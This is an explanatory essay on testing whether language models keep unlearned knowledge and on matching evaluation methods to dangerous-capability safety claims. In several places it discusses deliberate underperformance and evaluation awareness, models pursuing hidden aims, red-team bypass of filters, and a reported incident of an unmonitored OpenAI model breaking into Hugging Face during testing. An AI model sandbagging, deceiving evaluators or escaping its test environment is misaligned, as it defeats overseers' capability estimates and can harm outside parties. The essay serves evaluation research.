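Researchers can also look for information that a probe can't read by copying activations into the original model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copied activations from an unlearned model into the original one at the points where it predicts the answer, then measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. A small fall suggests that the copied activations still carry the answer. But the original model might be supplying the answer itself, so they also copied in activations from a never-taught baseline and divided the first fall by the second. A ratio of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that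 it is as absent as in the baseline. In one layer, the falls were 0.299 and 1.299, a ratio of 0.23.

That layer comes from a case in which the right answer was "historical fiction". The average score across layers was 0.209, which suggests that most of the information survived. The logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's final scoring step directly to activations from earlier layers, gave 0.801 for the same fact. According to Lee and colleagues, unlearning had changed the activations into a form that the original model's later layers could decode but the fixed scoring step could not. Such large gaps between the methods may be unusual. On 60 models whose training was known, copying activations distinguished models trained on the facts from the others with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens.

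The outputs may also help distinguish an unlearned model from one that was never taught the fact. In Kaleem's experiments, every unlearned model gave the right city a much lower probability than the never-taught baseline did. For Qwen3 after RMU, the difference was about 8 nats, a factor of roughly 3,000. Training that never included the fact would not lower the probability of the right city in particular. But unlearning may have lowered the probability of every city for that person, so a tester should also compare the right city with the other eleven. If the right city is consistently the least probable, the weights still carry information about which answer is right, even though the model never gives that answer.

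### A forecast for the model but not for the fact

If internal traces of an answer mean that the answer could return, they should predict what happens when someone retrains the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) tested this on 398 publicly available models, each of which had been made to unlearn facts about fictional authors by one of eight methods.

Their measure estimates which tokens a model's later layers would favour, given the activations in its middle layers. For questions on which the model does not output the missing name, it counts how often part of that name is among the ten most favoured tokens. It then scales the result so that a never-taught baseline scores 0 and the original model scores 1. If part of the name appears in the top ten for 40% of the questions in the unlearned model, 10% in the baseline and 60% in the original, the score is (40 − 10) / (60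 − 10), or 0.6. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access to the missing names than the baseline.

Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about other forgotten authors. Models with higher scores recovered more answers, after allowing for what the baseline gained from the same retraining (rank correlation +0.35), and needed fewer steps to do it (−0.70). The first correlation is modest, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in the models' ranks, while the second accounts for about half.

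The measure could not predict which answers would return. Its AUROC for individual facts was 0.504 in the version the researchers specified in advance and 0.555 in a broader version, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probability a model assigned to the answer before retraining was only a slightly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.582.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly blocks a route that many facts share. Retraining on a few facts would reopen the route, and the details of the retraining would determine which of the others came back first. This explanation fits both results, though the experiment does not test it directly. If it is right, a tester could predict which of two models is likely to recover more founding years, but not whether the WHO's would be among them.

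The forecast also failed when the researchers trained models to score low. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence of erasure if the developer used the same measure during training.

### Facts a model can recite but not give as answers

In the cases so far, a model could no longer answer questions it once answered. A model can also memorise a fact in training and never be able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with their biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

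When each person had one biography, with the details always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each detail in the text more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. Larger models, up to 1,350 passes through the text and many fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. The results changed when the training text described each person in more than one way:

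| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies, worded differently but in the same order | 41% |
| One biography's sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, with different wording and random orders | 96.6% |

Probes suggested why. With one biography per person, a probe could not predict the employer from the person's name, but it was almost always right just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently tied the employer to the sentences before it instead of to the name. An access table for this model would show the employer as available after most of the biography and after almost no other text. With five varied biographies, the probe could read all six details almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

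Varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about that group. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Including questions about half of the people in the original training, instead of saving those questions for fine-tuning, also raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%.

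These experiments give a reason to be cautious about the last row of the table of patterns. Fine-tuning on questions about some people and testing on others is essentially how Deeb and Roger look for surviving knowledge, and here it failed even though the weights held almost every fact. Deeb and Roger guard against this by giving the original model the same retraining. If the original also fails, the unlearned model's failure is not evidence that the facts were erased.

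The next step in such a case is to recreate the conditions in which the model learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues do this by giving a model the passage that comes before the fact in its Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, and asking it to continue. By this test, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. When asked directly, it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Rarely visited subjects probably also have fewer and less varied descriptions elsewhere, so we would expect this gap in recall from Allen-Zhu and Li's results. However, a long passage can make an answer easier to guess, so researchers should give a never-taught baseline the same passage before crediting the model with the fact.

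## Which test a safety claim about dangerous capabilities needs

A developer who states that a model lacks a dangerous capability could mean several different things. As a harmless stand-in, take the ability to read Gabelsberger, a German shorthand of the nineteenth century that few people still know. The developer might be making any of these claims:

- *The hosted-model claim:* people who use the model through the company's website cannot get it to transcribe the shorthand.
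- *The released-weights claim:* people who download the weights cannot cheaply make the model transcribe it.
- *The removal claim:* the weights no longer contain knowledge of the shorthand.
- *The no-withholding claim:* when testers asked for transcripts, the model performed as well as it could.
- *The own-ends claim:* the model cannot use the shorthand in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it.

| Claim | Tests that bear on it | Tests mostly beside the point | Result that would refute it |
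|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Skilled testers question the finished product, with its filters and tools. | Probes and retraining, unless the company lets users fine-tune | A user gets a good transcript by a method that works repeatedly. |
| Released weights | A capable team retrains the model and records the full cost. | Refusal rates, and filters on the company's website | Retraining restores the ability for less than the same help costs elsewhere. |
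| Removal | Testers retrain on some facts and test others, and compare the model with a never-taught baseline. | Refusals, and low scores on direct questions | The model recovers left-out facts that the baseline cannot produce. |
| No withholding | Testers fine-tune on good demonstrations, look for scores below chance and run recognition tests. | Filters outside the model, and how well users do with it | A few examples restore far more ability than a never-taught baseline gains from them. |
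| Own ends | Testers set long tasks with the tools the model will have, and check what it does when it appears unobserved. | Outsiders' failed attempts to extract the knowledge | The model uses the knowledge for an aim nobody gave it, or a test shows that it could. |

### Why evidence for one claim may not support another

A company can make the hosted-model claim true with a filter that blocks every transcript, even if the weights contain everything needed to write one. Retraining would reveal the knowledge, but people who can use the model only through a website can't retrain it.

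Removing the knowledge does not guarantee that the hosted-model claim is true either. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A hosted model that can search the web might find a shorthand manual and use it, so testers need to try the product with its tools on.

The released-weights claim is about how much effort it would take to give the model the knowledge or bring it back. The claim can be true even if the model still has the knowledge, as long as bringing it back is hard. A developer who has shown only that the knowledge is gone has more work to do before releasing the weights, because even a model that never had the knowledge could make the claim false if it could learn the shorthand from a scanned textbook in an afternoon.

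Testers first have to deal with open refusals to support the no-withholding claim. If a model declines 90 of 100 requests for a transcript and fails the other ten, its score is almost no evidence of what it can do. Developers often train a "helpful-only" version to comply with nearly every request. If that version also scores badly, it may lack the ability or be underperforming. Testers can fine-tune it on good demonstrations to find out which.

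The own-ends claim is the hardest to test, because a model could act on knowledge that its answers do not show. Suppose a model always answers 1949 when asked when the WHO was founded, but correctly files the founding documents under 1948 when it catalogues an archive. Its wrong answers would not show that the fact has no effect on what it does. The correct filing does not refute the own-ends claim, since cataloguing was the model's job. But if testers instructed the model to pursue a hidden aim and it did so without anyone noticing, that would refute the claim that it cannot do this. A developer could still argue that the model will not do it, but that argument needs evidence about the model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

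### Limits on people and limits on the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Josh Clymer, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on the dangerous performance a person could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for dangerous performance that something in deployment might trigger.

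Limits on what people can get from a model and limits on what the model may do may use the same techniques, but each relies on a different stand-in. To limit what people can get, a developer uses a red team, testers who play attackers, in place of hostile users. The limit holds if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. To limit what the model may do, the developer replaces the model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. This limit depends on whether the replacement is at least as dangerous as the real model.

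Safety claims about a hosted model or released weights need evidence about the limits of what people can get the model to do. Claims about whether a model withholds a capability, or could use it for its own ends, need evidence about the limits of what the model itself can do. If 20 experts try for a month to get a shorthand transcript and fail, that is good evidence about most users. It is much weaker evidence about what the model might do during an unsupervised task that none of the experts thought to set.

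Even for safeguards that limit what people can do with a model, a red team's skill may not make up for making far fewer attempts than users. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a filter. A red team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If users then make 100,000 such attempts, about ten will succeed.

One response is to compare the red team with a large group of real people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. In October 2026 the company announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. This comparison supports the claim about the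 hosted model more directly than a count of failed attempts would. It is not evidence about what someone could do with the weights, because they could run the model without the filter.

### What current rules and company frameworks require

Companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise the risk that evaluators miss abilities or that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. At a minimum, evaluators must be as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must test it with the tools and in the setting that the company expects its users to have.

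The code also requires signatories to test whether their safeguards survive attack, including by fine-tuning. Evaluation teams must have adequate access, which may include the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can use probes and interventions as well as questions. They also need enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks. The code does not specify which test supports which claim, so a company could follow it carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results.

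OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) asks evaluators to approximate everything that the attackers it considers could get out of a model. Evaluators should use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses, and should fine-tune the model if OpenAI will release its weights. The framework also says that OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the point of such testing is to find an upper bound.

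The framework is right that a test result shows only what the testers could get the model to do, since someone may later do better. But as the objection says, a safety claim has to cover what attackers could get it to do. To support that claim with a test result, the developer also needs either an argument that attackers are unlikely to outperform the testers or a safety margin wide enough that it would not matter if they did.

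The same framework places deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards among its "Research Categories", areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. It therefore gives less formal weight to the no-withholding and own-ends claims than to misuse. That weighting may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was writing a new framework because the current one no longer fitted the systems it was building.

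Anthropic has moved away from fixed elicitation rules. Its early policy included rules such as using 1% of computing power on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below a threshold. In October 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of attackers, because specific methods can go out of date. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets no fixed amount of elicitation but requires the company to publish a risk report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months.

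The policy recommends that developers make different arguments for different threats. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models with extensive access to sensitive systems, the developer should argue that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The evidence for this may include tests of ability, limits on access, monitoring, and signs that the models don't tend to deceive people.

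In its case against sabotage, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known faults in their aims is low, and that severe unknown faults affecting all their behaviour are very unlikely. It also lists ways it might be wrong, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes. Either error would weaken the no-withholding claim and, with it, the own-ends claim.

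Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, explains that each level has an "alert threshold" slightly below it, and a model that reaches the threshold may soon reach the level. This gives some protection against tests that underestimate a model's capabilities. The framework also sets a lower, "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, which is relevant to the own-ends claim.

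Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates these questions. It has one section on elicitation in general and others on elicitation for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. It treats loss of control separately from misuse. Its assessment of weapons risks also has a section on deliberate underperformance and on whether the model knows that it is being evaluated.

Published results are hard to compare unless companies say how they elicited them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the practices of eight companies with the EU code. It noted that on some weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported how often the model succeeded at least once in five attempts. A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts would score 83% on that measure (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts were independent.

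### OpenAI's worst-case test of released weights

To test the released-weights claim, testers need to do what a determined attacker would do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this with gpt-oss before OpenAI published its weights. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks relevant to the risk and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve security puzzles.

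OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company examined whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training tools, the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues report that it also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High.

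This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because the researchers changed the weights as an attacker could. It still depends on their skill and on how accurately OpenAI had measured o3. It also covers only the training methods of 2025, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights, so anyone who finds a better method later can apply it to the same model.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that, on most of the biology evaluations, at least one existing model scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

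The total risk can be large even if each new model adds only a little to it. Suppose each new open model raises the chance that some project succeeds by 10% over the previous one. After ten releases, the chance is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰).

For this reason, companies use different baselines. Google compares the help a model gives with a world without generative AI. Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023 when assessing help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its policy still lets the company argue that its models add little to the risks other developers' models already pose. But if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must explain the comparison and get approval from both its board and a separate oversight trust.

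### Comparing the cost of recovery with other sources of help

Suppose a developer has unlearned Gabelsberger shorthand from a model and wants to release the weights. Testers consider three ways someone could get a collection of letters transcribed and estimate the cost of each, valuing that person's time at €25 an hour.

| Cost | Retraining the released model | Learning from a textbook | Using another open model |
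|---|---|---|---|
| Materials or training examples | €1,200 | €100 | €0 |
| Computing | €300 | €0 | €0 |
| Time | 60 hours, €1,500 | 160 hours, €4,000 | 8 hours, €200 |
| Total | €3,000 | €4,100 | €200 |

The released model saves €1,100 compared with a world without AI, so the claim that people can't cheaply get this help from it looks false. But retraining it costs 15 times as much as using the other open model, which is already available, and nobody would bother. The testers could honestly report either conclusion, so they need to state the baseline.

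The result also depends on how reliable the retraining is. If it works half the time, a person will need two attempts on average. They can reuse the training examples, so the expected cost is €1,200 + 2 × €1,800, or €4,800, which makes the textbook cheaper.

Sharing can reverse this conclusion, because once the first person to retrain the model publishes the new weights, everyone else needs only the eight hours it takes to use them. If 100 people want transcripts, the average cost falls to about €250. So a recovery cost that would deter one person may matter little once weights are public, unless few people want the ability or those who recover it don't share it.

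Money is also an incomplete measure of danger. If the transcripts are a small part of a project that costs €1 million, saving €1,100 will hardly affect whether anyone attempts it. But if nobody on the project could otherwise read the letters, the model might determine whether the project succeeds. Evaluators therefore also need to know how much a model changes what people accomplish.

### Whether knowing facts is the danger

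Most tests of hazardous knowledge are sets of questions, and models do very well on them. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A high score is strong evidence against the claim that a model lacks the knowledge, but weaker evidence that an untrained person with the model could do what the virologists can do.

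Controlled trials measure how much models help people by comparing those who have access to models with those who don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied biology tasks that people can do on a computer. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had such a background and could program, mostly did one longer task each. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

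That is a large effect, although the groups were small and the ratio does not show how good the novices became. It could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a skilled user may get more out of a model than a novice does. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards, which is a reason to doubt the hosted-model claim for at least some of that information.

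*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied the same question in a physical laboratory. In the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind, 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks in the summer of 2025, some with LLMs and the others with only the internet.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
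| Succeeded at growing cells, the task with the largest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in completing the series was not statistically significant, and the difference in growing cells fell just short of significance. The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have modestly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

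The first row of the table is weak evidence that models don't help. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the series, so a study of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Other analyses suggested that models helped participants start tasks and get further. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

Still, the laboratory study's results differ sharply from those of the computer-based trial. The laboratory study concludes that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

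### The argument from hands-on skill

The trial fits an argument that Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995). Drawing on interviews with designers and the history of how nuclear weapons spread, they argued that designing the weapons depends on skill and judgement that people gain from practice and pass on in person. If countries stopped designing them and no new generation learned the work, they argued, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work rather than simply follow documents.

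If this is true of weapons in general, a model that knows every published fact may still lack much of what a builder needs. Polanyi's example of the cyclist illustrates the kind of skill it would be missing.

One reply is that capable people can re-create missing skills. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a weapon design using only public sources. The laboratory considered the design credible, but the physicists never had to build it, so the experiment is better evidence about design than about the practical skills needed to build a weapon.

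A second reply is that more of the skill can be put into words than researchers think. "Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk" (Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments wrongly assume hands-on knowledge is essential. It cites people without formal training who carried out complex technical projects, and efforts to write down laboratory work in detail. It also objects that current tests overlook the help a model could give someone who already has practical skills.

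The last point limits what novice trials can show. A trained technician who lacks one piece of theory might gain much more from a model than a novice who lacks both theory and practice. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon concerns well-resourced teams that lack a rare specialist, which makes a trial of novices mostly irrelevant to it. Such teams may already have the practical skills, so the facts could be what they need.

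The argument also gives little reason to discount the risks in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out the work itself. According to OpenAI, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction, if it has suitable tools and access. The most relevant test of such a capability is to give the model the tools and see whether it completes the task, and a quiz on security facts adds little.

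### False alarms and false reassurance

A tester can wrongly conclude that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. False alarms often come from treating a proxy as the real thing, such as taking a high quiz score as proof that novices could do laboratory work. They can also come from a test that teaches the model the ability it was meant to detect. Testing many abilities makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 20 abilities that a model lacks will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

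False reassurance about a model's dangerous capabilities usually comes from not searching hard enough for them. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that evaluators need to test models at the upper limit of their abilities to avoid underestimating them. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy updates that a 2024 review found some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason in writing. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

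In a more serious case in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

Safeguards against such errors also have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing its models need. An overly broad filter can also block help for students, doctors and people who defend computer systems. These drawbacks are usually much less serious than a catastrophe, but a developer has to accept them every day, whether or not the danger is real.

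A simple rule can balance the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability after all the testing, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *R* the cost of false reassurance. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If false reassurance would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever *p* is above 9%. If it would do 50 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 2%.

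One failed attempt to bring out a hidden capability, as in the earlier example of fine-tuning with good demonstrations, might reduce *p* from 50% to about 5%. That is low enough to go without the safeguards when the ratio is ten, but not when it is 50. A second, independent test of the same quality would reduce *p* to about 0.25%. Repeating the fine-tuning with the same demonstrations would reduce it much less, because whatever made the first attempt miss the capability would probably make the second miss it too.

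A developer can also act before the evidence is clear. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed it.
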